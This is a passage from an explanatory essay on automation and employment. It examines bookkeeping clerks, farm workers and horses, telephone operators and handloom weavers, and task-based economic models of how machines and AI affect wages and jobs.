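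The spreadsheet is an even weaker explanation for the clerks' losses. Clerks spend much of their time recording transactions, handling payments and checking that records agree, and a spreadsheet does little of this by itself. Accounting packages do more of it, and electronic payments and invoices remove some of the data entry. The steep fall in full-time clerks also began two decades after VisiCalc went on sale. BLS attributes the decline it expects to "software innovations" in general.

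Payroll software probably explains less of the fall than one might think, because BLS counts payroll and timekeeping clerks separately. Some bookkeepers also run payroll, however. BLS expects the number of payroll and timekeeping clerks to fall by 16 percent by 2035. Offshoring is harder to rule out, because sending invoices to an office abroad reduces the number of American clerks just as software would. Neither Goldstein nor Harford tries to separate the two effects.

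### Did the clerks become accountants?

Some bookkeepers became accountants, but nobody in this debate says how many. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* says that some clerks may become accountants "with appropriate experience and additional education". The bureau's profile of accountants adds that some employers give experienced clerks junior accounting posts.

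The additional education is a serious obstacle for clerks who want to become accountants. A clerk typically needs some college courses but no degree, while an accountant typically needs a bachelor's degree. A certified public accountant needs 150 semester hours of college, 30 more than a normal four-year degree. According to Data USA, the average clerk is 49, which is late to start working toward either qualification.

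Median pay in May 2025 was $50,670 for clerks and $83,680 for accountants, so a clerk who moved from one median to the other would earn 65 percent more. A clerk at the 90th percentile earned $74,550, still less than the median accountant. Clerks earn about as much as the median American worker, and people could get the job without a degree. The accounting jobs that replaced it are well paid but mostly require one.

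Women hold 86.5 percent of clerk jobs and 59.4 percent of accountant jobs. Accounting was mostly male in 1980, so women as a group gained from its growth. But a young woman's gain from becoming an accountant doesn't compensate an older bookkeeper for her losses.

It's also unclear how many clerks lost their jobs. Harford writes that the programs put "hundreds of thousands of accounting clerks out of work", but a fall of 400,000 over 35 years is about 11,000 a year, and BLS now projects 144,100 openings a year to replace clerks who leave. If past turnover was anything like that, employers could have made the whole cut without dismissals, as banks could with tellers. In that case the main losers were people who would otherwise have become clerks, who aren't in any count of clerks or accountants.

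### What AI does to the work that was left

VisiCalc recalculated a model that a person had built. The AI assistants of 2025 and 2026 can build the spreadsheet from a request in plain English, suggest assumptions, run the alternatives and draft the explanation for the client. These are the tasks that, according to the "what if" argument, kept accountants busy. An accountant still has to find out what is missing from the records, judge whether an assumption is sensible and take responsibility for the result. The legal requirement for a certified accountant's signature protects some of this work, but it doesn't set how many accountants must do the work behind each signature.

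BLS expects AI to automate routine accounting tasks and make advisory work more prominent, without reducing overall demand. This projection resembles the spreadsheet story and depends on technology advancing at its historical pace. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), BLS warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' new ratings of each occupation's exposure to AI don't settle the matter either. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the ratings don't distinguish between AI that replaces a worker and AI that helps one, and the measures of what AI could do in theory assume systems no newer than mid-2023.

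Accounting firms are already growing without hiring many more accountants. CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted* reports that total jobs at these firms rose 8.8 percent between 2021 and 2025, while jobs for accountants and auditors rose only 1.2 percent. Most of the new jobs were in other areas, such as sales, technology, project management and data science. The figures don't show how much of this is due to AI, and a shortage of accountants could produce the same pattern.

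## What does the decline of farm work show?

The United States had about 11.6 million farm workers in 1910, more than in any census before or since. It now has about 2.2 million, roughly as many as in 1820. Consistent with the farm story, total employment rose by 101 million between 1955 and 2025, while farm employment fell by 4.2 million. Whether workers displaced by AI could also find other work depends on why the jobs outside farming existed and who managed to get them.

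### The count and the share

The census figures below come from USDA's *Farm Labor, Use of Fertilizer, Farm Expenditures, and Cash Rent*. The household survey figures come from BLS's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1935 to date*, except those for 2000 and 2025, which come from its *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*.

| Year | Farm workers, census | Share of labour force | Farm workers, household survey | Share of all employed |
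|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 2.07 million | 71.8% | | |
| 1850 | 4.90 million | 63.7% | | |
| 1880 | 8.58 million | 49.4% | | |
| 1910 | 11.59 million | 31.0% | | |
| 1930 | 10.47 million | 21.4% | | |
| 1940 | 8.83 million | 17.1% | 9.54 million | 20.1% |
| 1950 | 6.86 million | 11.6% | 7.16 million | 12.2% |
| 1970 | | | 3.46 million | 4.4% |
| 1990 | | | 3.22 million | 2.7% |
| 2000 | | | 2.46 million | 1.8% |
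| 2025 | | | 2.23 million | 1.4% |

*The census figures include workers from age 10 through 1930 and from age 14 afterwards.*

Farming's share of the workforce was already falling when the census series began. Lebergott (1966), in *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960*, estimated it at about 74 percent in 1800 and 81 percent in 1810, so the share probably peaked around 1810, a century before the number of farm workers peaked. Estimates for such early years are rough, and Lebergott's figure for 1820 is seven points above the census figure.

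During that century, farmers replaced the scythe with the horse-drawn mower and the hoe with the steel plough. The number of farm workers still rose more than fivefold, because the American population rose more than ninefold and the country was settling new land. Exports helped too. Lebergott describes American wheat flooding European markets after 1860, and British farm employment fell by 15 percent over the next two decades. Some of the new American farm jobs probably replaced British ones.

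The household survey shows 800,000 fewer farm workers in 2000 than in 1999, almost certainly because of a change in classification. The count also depends on the season. In 1959 it ranged from 4.7 million in January to 7.2 million in June. But the long decline is far too large for classification or season to explain, and it has now more or less stopped. USDA Economic Research Service's *Farm Labor* describes employment as stable since 1990, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects almost no change in agriculture, forestry and fishing jobs between 2024 and 2034.

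Pardey and Alston estimate in *The Drivers of U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth* that farms produced 4.6 times as much in 2007 as in 1910, with 80 percent less labour. The fall in farm workers overstates how much labour this saved, because farmers now buy tractors and diesel from people counted in other industries, whereas in 1910 they raised horses and grew the feed themselves. Farms' use of purchased materials and services more than doubled between 1948 and 2023, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*.

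### Why cheaper food meant more work elsewhere

A small example shows what happens to jobs when food gets cheaper and families spend most of the savings on other things.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers who all earn the same wage, and labour is the only cost. A farm worker grows 2 units of food a year, and any other worker makes 1 unit of manufactured goods. If each person eats 1 unit of food, the economy needs 50 farm workers. The other 50 workers make 50 units of goods, and everyone spends half their wages on food.

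Now better farming methods raise a farm worker's output from 2 units to 8. Food costs a quarter of what it did, so people eat 20 percent more, or 120 units. Growing that much takes only 15 farm workers. The other 35 go into manufacturing, where output rises from 50 units to 85. People now spend 15 percent of their wages on food and 85 percent on goods, and all 100 workers still have jobs. People would have had to eat four times as much as before to keep 50 workers in farming.

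In the example, the 35 former farm workers find new jobs only because people want 70 percent more manufactured goods and making those goods still takes human labour. If a new machine could make the goods as cheaply as it grew the food, the workers would have to compete with it in both sectors and might not earn their old wage.

The American figures follow the same pattern. Farm output per person rose by only about 40 percent between 1910 and 2007, while average income rose roughly sixfold. Farm prices rose less than half as fast as prices in general between 1948 and 2004, according to *Productivity Growth Drives Expanded Agricultural Production* (Kassel, MacDonald and Wang, 2008). *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* (Pardey and Alston, 2024) reports that farming's share of gross domestic product (GDP) fell from 17.4 percent in 1910 to 0.8 percent in 2018. Household food budgets shrank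 much less, because much of a grocery bill now pays for processing, transport and shops, where the jobs are also off the farm.

Between 1910 and 1960, farming lost 5.8 million workers by Lebergott's count. Manufacturing gained 8.8 million and trade 8.7 million, and the number of teachers tripled to 1.85 million. If farming had kept its 1910 share of the labour force, it would have employed 17 million more people in 1960 than it did. The rest of the economy therefore absorbed far more people than the 5.8 million that farming lost.

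Manufacturing's share of the labour force was already lower in 1960 than in 1920, and most of the later job growth was in services. Health care and social assistance now provides about 24 million jobs, more than ten times as many as farming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the sector to add nearly 2 million more between 2024 and 2034, while manufacturing employment stays flat.

### What let people move

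Farm machinery could do only a narrow range of tasks. A tractor can pull a plough, but it can't keep a ledger or nurse a patient. Factories had their own machines, but people had to feed, mend and supervise them. Workers displaced by one kind of machine could therefore move to work that no machine could yet do.

Growing cities created much of the demand for that work. Construction employment more than doubled between 1880 and 1910, and Lebergott connects this increase to population growth. More than 6 million immigrants arrived in the 1880s. They needed houses and shops, but they also competed for factory jobs with people leaving farms.

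Schooling contributed less to the early part of the shift away from farm work than to the later part. Lebergott calculates that in 1870 the average enrolled child attended school for less than four months of the year, and he doubts that formal education did much for nineteenth-century growth. The non-farm labour force still nearly tripled between 1870 and 1900. Secondary schooling mattered more once offices and schools were hiring. Fewer than one in ten young Americans finished high school in 1910, but about half did by 1940.

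The shift was also slow enough for much of it to happen between generations. If a working life lasts 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so an occupation that no young people enter can shrink at that rate without anyone changing trades. From 1910 to 1940, the number of farm workers fell by only about 0.9 percent a year, so most of the decline could have come from farmers' children choosing other work. Between 1950 and 1970, the number fell by 3.6 percent a year, which is too fast for retirement alone, so many adults must have left in mid-career. An occupation that lost half its jobs in ten years would shrink by about 7 percent a year.

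Few of the people who left farming were employees. In 1950, about three quarters of farm workers were self-employed farmers or members of their families, and this group then shrank faster than the hired workforce. For them, displacement usually meant selling the farm, giving up a lease or not taking over from their parents, rather than being dismissed.

### Pushed out or drawn away

Machines pushed some people out of farming, while better jobs drew others away and left farmers to buy machines to replace them. The balance seems to have shifted toward machines pushing people out around 1950.

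The evidence that work elsewhere pulled people off farms is strongest in the early decades. In 1920, American farms had about 246,000 tractors, according to census figures in Southeast AgNet (2026). That was fewer than one for every twenty farms, yet the number of farm workers was already falling. Pardey and Alston estimate that between 1910 and 1950 productivity grew by 1.93 percent a year outside farming and 0.83 percent within it, and they write that growth elsewhere attracted labour away from farms. In 1900, farming used 37.9 percent of the country's labour to produce 15.5 percent of its GDP, so the average worker elsewhere produced more than three times as much by value as the average farm worker. Part of that gap reflects the machinery and buildings that other workers had, but it still gave people a strong reason to leave.

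The Depression provides a rough test of whether people left farms mainly because machines replaced them. If so, they should have kept leaving when factories had stopped hiring. Farm employment fell by only 6 percent between 1935 and 1940, when unemployment was between 14 and 20 percent. It fell by 10 percent over the next five years as unemployment dropped below 2 percent, although some of those who left joined the armed forces. Lebergott attributes the decline between 1930 and 1950 partly to better alternatives and partly to a fall in "disguised unemployment", meaning people who stayed on farms with too little to do.

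After 1950, productivity grew faster on farms than elsewhere, and the farm workforce halved in twenty years. That looks more like push, but *The U.S. Farm Sector*, a chapter from the US Department of Agriculture, names both mechanization and rising wages off the farm as causes. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Caunedo and Keller in which improvements in capital were the main reason workers left agriculture. This result is not purely evidence of push, because better machines in factories also made factory jobs more attractive.

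When there were few jobs to go to, people on farms fell behind other workers. Dividing farming's share of GDP by its share of labour gives a rough measure of what a farm worker produced relative to the average worker. On Pardey and Alston's figures, this ratio fell from 58 percent in the 1910s to 43 percent in the 1920s and 33 percent in the 1930s. Crop prices had collapsed after the First World War, and many farmers still owed money on land they had bought during the boom. Gardner (2006) writes in *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century* that farming never regained the optimism it had before 1920, and calls the people who left for the cities its "refugees".

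Southern sharecroppers had the least protection. They worked a landlord's fields for a share of the crop, and many didn't own even the mule they ploughed with. From 1933, the federal government paid cotton growers to leave some of their land unplanted. Most of the money went to landlords, many of whom evicted tenants they no longer needed and bought tractors. These evictions came during the Depression, years before the wartime boom created jobs in the cities.

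Gardner writes that by 2000 the owners of the surviving farms had far higher income and wealth than farmers before 1920, even relative to the rest of the population. Hired workers gained less. In 2024, non-supervisory farm workers earned $18.12 an hour, about 60 percent of the $30.13 that non-supervisory workers earned outside farming, although the gap had been wider in 1990. Between 2020 and 2022, about 42 percent of hired crop workers were not legally authorized to work in the United States.

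### The horses

Tractors also replaced horses, which were not put to other work. Earlier machinery had increased the demand for horses, because the new mowers and ploughs needed animals to pull them. The number of horses on American farms grew from about 10 million in 1880 to nearly 20 million in 1910. Someone looking at that record in 1910 could have concluded that machines would not replace horses.

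Farms had more than 25 million working animals, including mules, in 1920. That number fell to about 14 million in 1940 and 4.1 million in 1954. By 1954, farms had 4.7 million tractors.

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief used horses to make two arguments about people. The first, in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), was about output per worker, the usual measure of productivity. He pointed out that as tractors replaced horses between 1920 and 1954, the harvest per horse would have risen sixfold even if the total harvest had not grown, because so few horses were left. Likewise, higher output per farm worker doesn't show that farm workers gained.

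Leontief (1983) also predicted, in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, that the human role in production would shrink as the horse's had. In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that older machines had replaced muscle, but computers were taking over the functions of the human nervous system, in services as well as factories. He also wrote, in a text reposted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), that a machine could in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions.

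So far, the forecast has been wrong about employment. The share of American adults with a job was 57.8 percent in 1982, a recession year, and 59.7 percent in 2025. Computers took over many tasks that consist of following instructions, but people still had plenty of other tasks to do.

Leontief's comparison of workers to horses holds only if machines can also do the jobs that displaced people would move into. Horses had little other work to move into because they were used mainly for pulling things, and trucks took over hauling in the cities while tractors took over ploughing. Displaced farm workers could learn jobs that machines could not do alone, such as running a lathe or keeping a shop. The more kinds of work AI can do, the closer people's position comes to that of the horses in this respect.

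People have other advantages over horses besides learning. They can own property, so a farmer could buy a tractor himself or sell his land to a neighbour who had one. They can vote, and farmers used their votes to win price supports and subsidies. They are also customers, and factories could hire former farm workers partly because workers spent their wages on what the factories made.

Not everyone has these advantages. Sharecroppers owned very little, and federal policy favoured their landlords. In much of the South, most Black sharecroppers and many poor white ones could not vote. Being a customer helps only people with money to spend. If income moved from workers to the owners of machines, the owners could do more of the buying.

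In one respect, people are worse placed than horses. Farmers bred fewer foals as they needed fewer horses, so the number of horses fell along with the work, but the number of people does not fall when employers need fewer workers.

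## Are these cases typical, and how did the displaced workers fare?

Over the past century, American occupations whose tasks new technology could do have grown more slowly, on average, than others. Workers already in those jobs lost the most, especially older workers. The popular stories give a happier impression, partly because they aren't a random sample of cases.

### How a case becomes a parable

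People retell the teller story because it is surprising that a cash machine didn't replace the person who dispenses cash. Few people repeat the story when a machine does replace the worker, because that is what they expect to happen.

Suppose machines take over many of the tasks in 100 occupations, and 70 of the occupations shrink while 30 grow. Writers who want a counterintuitive example will choose from the 30. Each of their stories can be accurate, but a reader who knows all of them still can't tell how often occupations shrink. Pessimists also choose examples that suit their view, such as horses losing their work to engines.

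Writers also choose when to tell a story. Bessen's teller chart ended in 2010, the accounting figures became famous before the number of full-time accountants began to fall, and Obama made his gloomier remark after four years of teller cuts. An occupation can grow for decades after a machine arrives and then shrink, so a story that was true at first may be badly out of date by the time others repeat it.

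Bessen concluded from two kinds of evidence that the ATM "may be more a representative example than an exception".

### One occupation in sixty years

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) checked what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census. Elevator operator was the only one whose disappearance he attributed largely to automation. The World Economic Forum made this finding the headline of a 2017 article, *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated*, and Time's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* presents it as a reason for optimism about AI.

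According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, 32 other occupations vanished because demand for them disappeared, and five because they became technologically obsolete. Including the one lost to automation, that makes 38, or about 14 percent of the list. Bessen classes telegraph operators as obsolete rather than automated because customers stopped wanting the service. That distinction is sensible for a study of automation, but it would have mattered little to telegraph operators, who lost their jobs to a new technology either way.

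The count also shows very little about the number of jobs. An occupation counts as surviving as long as some people still do the work. Farming survived, although the number of farm workers fell by about two thirds between 1950 and 2000. Telephone operators survived too, though Bessen names them as a shrinking occupation. A list drawn up in 1950 also can't include any occupation that machines had already eliminated.

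Bessen concluded, more narrowly than the headlines, that automation is nearly always partial and that partial automation can either raise or lower employment. To find out which is more common, he compared the growth of occupations since 1980 with the share of their workers who used computers. At the average level of use, computer use was associated with employment growth of about 1.7 percent a year. But an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in its industry used computers more. Subtracting this effect left a gain of only 0.45 percent a year.

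This test gives a favourable view of automation because it measures computer use among people who still have the job. In his desktop publishing example, graphic designers count as the automated occupation because they used the software, and their numbers grew. The job losses among the typesetters they replaced appear only in the part he subtracts.

### What the patent record shows

A fairer test would start from the technologies and follow every occupation they could affect, whatever happened to it. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Technology and Labor Markets*, published by the Brookings Institution. They collected the text of American patents from 1836 to 2024, then had a large language model search the web and list the tasks of each census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, which gave about 14 tasks per occupation.

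Next, the researchers used software to turn each patent summary and each task into a string of numbers that represents its meaning. They treated a task as exposed to a patent if the two were more similar than 95 percent of pairs. For example, the patents for automatic telephone exchanges match the work of telephone operators. For each occupation, they calculated the average exposure of its tasks and how unevenly that exposure was spread, and compared both numbers with the occupation's growth in the census.

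An occupation whose average exposure was one standard deviation above the mean, higher than in roughly five out of six occupations, grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade than one at the mean, and more than 20 points less over two decades. Inventors may aim at occupations where workers are scarce, which could distort the comparison. A second estimate therefore used patenting in each field as predicted from earlier breakthroughs in other fields, and the result was nearly the same. The main exception is 1880 to 1920, when the data show no clear effect and census job titles were less consistent.

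The damage was smaller when exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. For the same average exposure, one standard deviation more concentration was associated with 6 to 7 points more growth over a decade. Schmidt and colleagues think this is because workers shift their time to tasks the machine can't do.

In a comment that appears with the paper, the economist Christina Patterson suggests a less hopeful reading. She asked a language model to list the tasks of a telephone operator in the 1920s. Most of the twelve it listed, such as plugging in cords and watching lights, were parts of a single task, connecting calls. Because the study gives every listed task equal weight, a machine that takes over the main task of a job can appear to have a small effect on many tasks, while the effect of a machine that changes only one or two minor tasks appears concentrated. The result may therefore mean only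 that occupations do better when machines don't take over their main task. If so, it gives little reason for optimism about people whose main task AI can do.

Exposure is a poor predictor of growth in any single occupation. Growth rates over a decade had a standard deviation of about 75 percentage points, and exposure and the other factors in the main estimates together never explain more than 7 percent of the variation. If growth rates follow a bell curve, an occupation with exposure one standard deviation above average would still grow faster than one with average exposure about 44 percent of the time. It is therefore easy to find true examples of jobs that survived automation, as well as jobs that did not.

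These estimates compare occupations with one another, so they can't show whether technology raised or lowered the total number of jobs. Anything that affected all occupations equally drops out of the comparison. The study is evidence against the claim that automated occupations usually fare as well as others, but it doesn't test the farm story's claim about total employment.

### Would AI follow the same pattern?

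For most of the twentieth century, new technology mainly replaced manual work. Occupations whose manual tasks were exposed to new technology declined relative to others in both halves of the period since 1910. Occupations whose cognitive tasks were exposed grew faster than others between 1910 and 1970, but more slowly than others after 1960, when computers began to do some office work. Exposure of tasks that involve dealing with people had no clear effect in either period.

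Technology shifted demand toward occupations whose workers were better educated, better paid and more often female. From 1910 to 2020, employment in the most educated fifth of occupations grew 3.1 percentage points a year faster than in the least educated fifth. Schmidt and colleagues attribute about a third of that gap to technology.

They expect AI to partly reverse this. In their main scenario, AI can do any cognitive task that takes less than a year to learn. Tasks that take one to five years to learn are half as exposed to AI, and tasks that need longer training stay with people. The price of AI falls by 14 percent a year for a decade, the same rate at which computer prices fell between 1984 and 2015. Demand for the most educated fifth of occupations then falls by 0.65 percent a year relative to the least educated fifth, or about 6 percent over the decade. Occupations that need a mid-level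 education lose the most.

In the scenario, clerical and technical jobs lose 0.85 percent a year compared with jobs in production, transport and construction. Managers lose 0.59 percent, and sales and professional jobs lose 0.29 percent. Occupations with the most women lose 0.53 percent a year compared with those with the fewest, mainly because so many women do clerical work. The gap between the most and least educated occupations nearly doubles when another published measure of which tasks AI can do is used.

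The direction of this forecast comes largely from its assumptions. If AI replaces cognitive work and nothing new replaces manual work, manual occupations must gain by comparison. William Kerr, another commentator on the paper, points out that firms are investing heavily in robots that use AI, and says that "all bets are off" once these are included. The model also has no new tasks, and it leaves out expert work almost by definition. Like the historical estimates, it only ranks occupations against each other, so builders could gain relative to other workers while demand falls for everyone.

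### The people already in the job

Schmidt and colleagues also followed age groups from one census to the next, to test whether occupations shrink mainly through retirement and fewer new entrants, as farming could have done before 1940. They found that existing workers left too. Over ten years, one standard deviation more exposure went with a loss of about 2 percentage points among workers who started the decade aged 16 to 25, 7 points among those aged 26 to 45, and 11 points among those aged 46 to 65. The researchers think older workers suffered more because more of their skills were specific to the old technology.

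A census of age groups can't show where the missing workers went, so Kerr cites a Swedish study by Edin and others (2023), which followed people whose occupations lost at least a quarter of their jobs between 1986 and 2013. They worked 2.1 percent fewer years and earned 5 percent less over the period than similar people in other occupations. Those who had been the lowest paid in their occupation earned about 10 percent less. The average losses were moderate, and the occupations declined over almost three decades.

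### Telephone operators

The best American evidence on individuals comes from a much more abrupt change. In 1920, operators connected nearly all telephone calls by plugging cords into a switchboard. About 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women did this job at any one time, and far more did it at some point, because up to 40 percent of operators left each year. Over the next two decades, AT&T, the country's largest employer, installed machinery that let callers dial local numbers themselves.

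Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the fact that cities switched at different times. They found the dates in AT&T's archives and local newspapers. They focused on about 2,800 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually switched at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched. Sometimes there was no obvious reason for the order. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

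When a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost immediately. To find out what happened to the women who already had the job, Feigenbaum and Gross had to trace them to the next census, ten years later. This is normally very hard because most women changed their names when they married, but they used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to follow about 27,000 operators. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, and compared cities that switched with cities that didn't.

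Ten years later, women who had been operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those in other cities. Most operators would have left the job within ten years anyway, which limited the size of this gap. The damage was concentrated among women who were over 25 at the start, many of whom had made the job a career. They were 12 to 14 points less likely to be operators and about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Few found another job in the telephone industry or at a private switchboard.

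Comparing women at ten-year intervals doesn't show what happened to them in between. A government survey from the time, which Feigenbaum and Gross also report, covered 78 displaced operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18 and 33 had found work in other industries, so about a third apparently had no job. Many of the 78 had been unemployed for a time, and many earned less than before.

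Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as young women in cities that had not switched. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others worked in restaurants at lower pay. The study found no sign that wages for young women fell overall, although wage data from the period are thin. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Depression had left little demand for labour.

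These later cohorts are the best evidence in this literature for the claim that automation does not reduce total employment. But the switch removed only about 2 percent of young women's jobs in a city, at a time when offices were hiring. AI can now do the kind of clerical work that these women took instead.

The slow national spread of automatic telephone exchanges did not protect the women who lost their jobs as operators, because in any one city the final switch took a few minutes. Inventors had working automatic exchanges in the 1890s, but AT&T did not finish converting its network until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to how many of the company's other activities depended on the operators.

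### Handloom weavers

In Britain, handloom weavers kept their occupation for decades but lost most of their pay. They gained from automation at first, because spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful from the 1780s, which increased demand for weavers. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, puts their number at close to a quarter of a million at its peak, around 1810 to 1820. From the late 1790s, a good weaver earned more than a building labourer. Someone writing in 1805 could have cited the weavers as reassurance that automation helps workers.

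Allen argues that these high earnings, a gain from an earlier machine, helped bring about the power loom by giving inventors a reason to build it. The first commercial model was slower than a good hand weaver, but it was worth using because the women who ran it were paid less than the weavers it replaced.

MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* summarises research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Handloom weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but 25 percent less by 1820. The weavers' real wages dropped to about a quarter of their peak and then kept falling.

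Hundreds of thousands of people still stayed in handloom weaving. Their number did not start to fall until the 1830s, and they outnumbered factory workers in the cotton industry until 1833. Some refused factory jobs because of the conditions and the loss of control over their hours. Many could not get them, because for at least the first two decades of the century the factories did not grow fast enough to employ them. Lancashire, where many of the weavers lived, had no other booming industry, and machines had already taken over spinning.

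The power loom may not explain the whole collapse in wages. According to MIT's account, it spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820, but Allen writes that only a few firms had installed it by 1820. If Allen is right, much of the fall in wages before 1820 probably had other causes, such as the number of people who had joined the trade during the boom. The power loom is a much better explanation for the later fall, because the machines improved quickly after 1820 and the price of cloth kept dropping.

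### What a stable total can hide

The weavers' case shows that pay can collapse while employment holds steady. Their real wage fell to a quarter of its earlier level when there were still as many weavers as before, so the trade's total real pay also fell to a quarter. Employment figures alone would not have shown a problem until the 1830s.

The case of the telephone operators shows that it can also hide a change in who has the jobs. The table uses the national census counts in Feigenbaum and Gross, and its last column applies their percentages to the totals.

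| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators in other industries | Young, white, American-born women in the telephone industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | 52,000 |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 5,700 | 92,000 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 108,000 |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 41,200 | 42,000 |

*Young means aged 16 to 25.*

In 1930, almost a third of AT&T's telephones had dials, yet there were 46 percent more operators than in 1920. Those figures could have been used to reassure people about automation. By 1940, 60 percent of the telephones had dials, but the total number of operators had fallen by only 5 percent from 1930, because hotels, hospitals and large firms had hired operators for their own switchboards.

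But the number of young women working as telephone industry operators fell by 61 percent in those ten years. The dial was not the only cause, since more girls were staying in school and the Depression had reduced hiring. The remaining work, such as long-distance calls, needed experienced operators, and the job stopped being a common first job for young women. Older women held more of these jobs nationally in 1940 than in 1930, even though women over 25 lost the most when their own city switched to dial. The total doesn't show either fact, and the head counts for tellers and bookkeeping clerks could hide similar changes.

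## How do economists model a machine that takes over some tasks but not others?

Economists usually treat production as a list of tasks and ask, for each one, whether a person or a machine does it more cheaply. When machines take over some tasks, whether wages rise or fall depends largely on how much money the machines save.

Older models could not describe what happened to the handloom weavers. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the standard growth model of the 1950s, workers' share of income is fixed, so better technology raises wages as fast as it raises output. The model does not include tasks, so it cannot represent a machine taking over some of a worker's tasks.

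In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) modelled inventions that replace labour with capital, meaning machines, software and buildings. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers would take over tasks that people do by following explicit rules, but would help people with problem-solving and complex communication instead of replacing them. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) modelled both automation and the creation of new tasks for people.

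### Who does each task?

In the simplest version of the model, which Aghion, Jones and Jones take from Zeira, a country's output depends on *n* tasks:

Y = A × X₁^a₁ × X₂^a₂ × … × Xₙ^aₙ

Y is total output, X₁ is how much of the first task gets done, X₂ is how much of the second gets done, and so on. A is general productivity, which covers anything that makes the whole economy more efficient. The exponents a₁ to aₙ are weights that add up to one, and each is the share of all spending that goes to that task. If checking invoices has a weight of 0.02, it makes up 2 percent of firms' costs.

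The elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ equals one, a task's share of spending stays the same when the task becomes cheaper, because firms buy proportionally more of it. If σ is below one, its share falls, which leaves a larger share for the tasks people still do.

Each task goes to whichever of labour or capital does it more cheaply. Let w be the wage and r the cost of using a machine for the same time. If a worker completes p units of the task in that time and a machine completes m, the machine does the task when

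r/m < w/p

A clerk who earns $30 an hour and checks ten invoices an hour costs $3 per invoice, so a firm will prefer software that costs $1 per invoice. Where clerks earn $5 an hour, checking an invoice by hand costs 50 cents, so the firm keeps the clerk. This is why, in Zeira's model, only countries with high productivity adopt labour-saving inventions. Allen's argument that weavers' high earnings encouraged the power loom follows the same logic. If nobody has invented a machine for the task, m is zero and the task stays with people at any wage.

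The rule assumes that a machine and a worker produce exactly the same thing. In *Automation*, a review of this research, Restrepo (2023) defends the assumption for narrow tasks such as welding a car part but notes that some customers might prefer to deal with a person.

Restrepo also distinguishes automation from improvements to machines that already do a task. When a factory replaces a steam engine with an electric motor, production gets cheaper and no worker loses a task, so no loss offsets the gain.

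### Three effects on wages

Adding up the weights of all the tasks that people do gives the labour share, s. Total pay is therefore s × Y, and dividing it among L workers gives the average wage:

w = s × Y/L

In any economy, the wage by definition equals the labour share, s, times output per worker. The equation is more useful when σ is one, because s then depends only on which tasks people do.

Suppose people do tasks with a combined weight of 0.60, and machines take over 0.10 of that. The labour share falls from 0.60 to 0.50. This is the displacement effect, and by itself it would cut wages by a sixth. But firms automated to save money, so the same number of workers can now produce more. This rise in output per worker (Y/L) is the productivity effect, and it increases demand for all the tasks that people still do.

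The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks for people. If these take 10 percent of all spending, the older tasks share the other 90 percent. The older tasks that people still do then account for 0.45 of spending instead of 0.50, and the new ones add 0.10, so the labour share recovers to 0.55.

These effects partly regulate one another in Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model. Automation makes labour cheaper, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to find new tasks for people. This self-correction fails if capital becomes cheap enough relative to wages. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) attributes slower American job growth since the late 1980s to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

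If the labour share falls from 0.60 to 0.50, wages rise only if output per worker grows by more than 20 percent, because 0.60 divided by 0.50 is 1.2. The table starts from output of $100,000 per worker.

| | Output per worker | Average wage | Income from capital, per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Output rises 2% | $102,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| Output rises 10% | $110,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 |
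| Output rises 20% | $120,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Output rises 40% | $140,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

The faster the labour share falls, the faster output per worker has to grow to keep wages level. If the share takes 30 years to fall that far, output per worker has to grow by 0.6 percent a year, compared with 3.7 percent a year if it takes five years.

Both the displacement effect and the productivity effect show up in data on industrial robots. Restrepo summarises a study of American industries in which going from no robots to ten per thousand workers raised an industry's value added by 12.5 percent, but cut employment by about 6 percent and the labour share by 5 percentage points.

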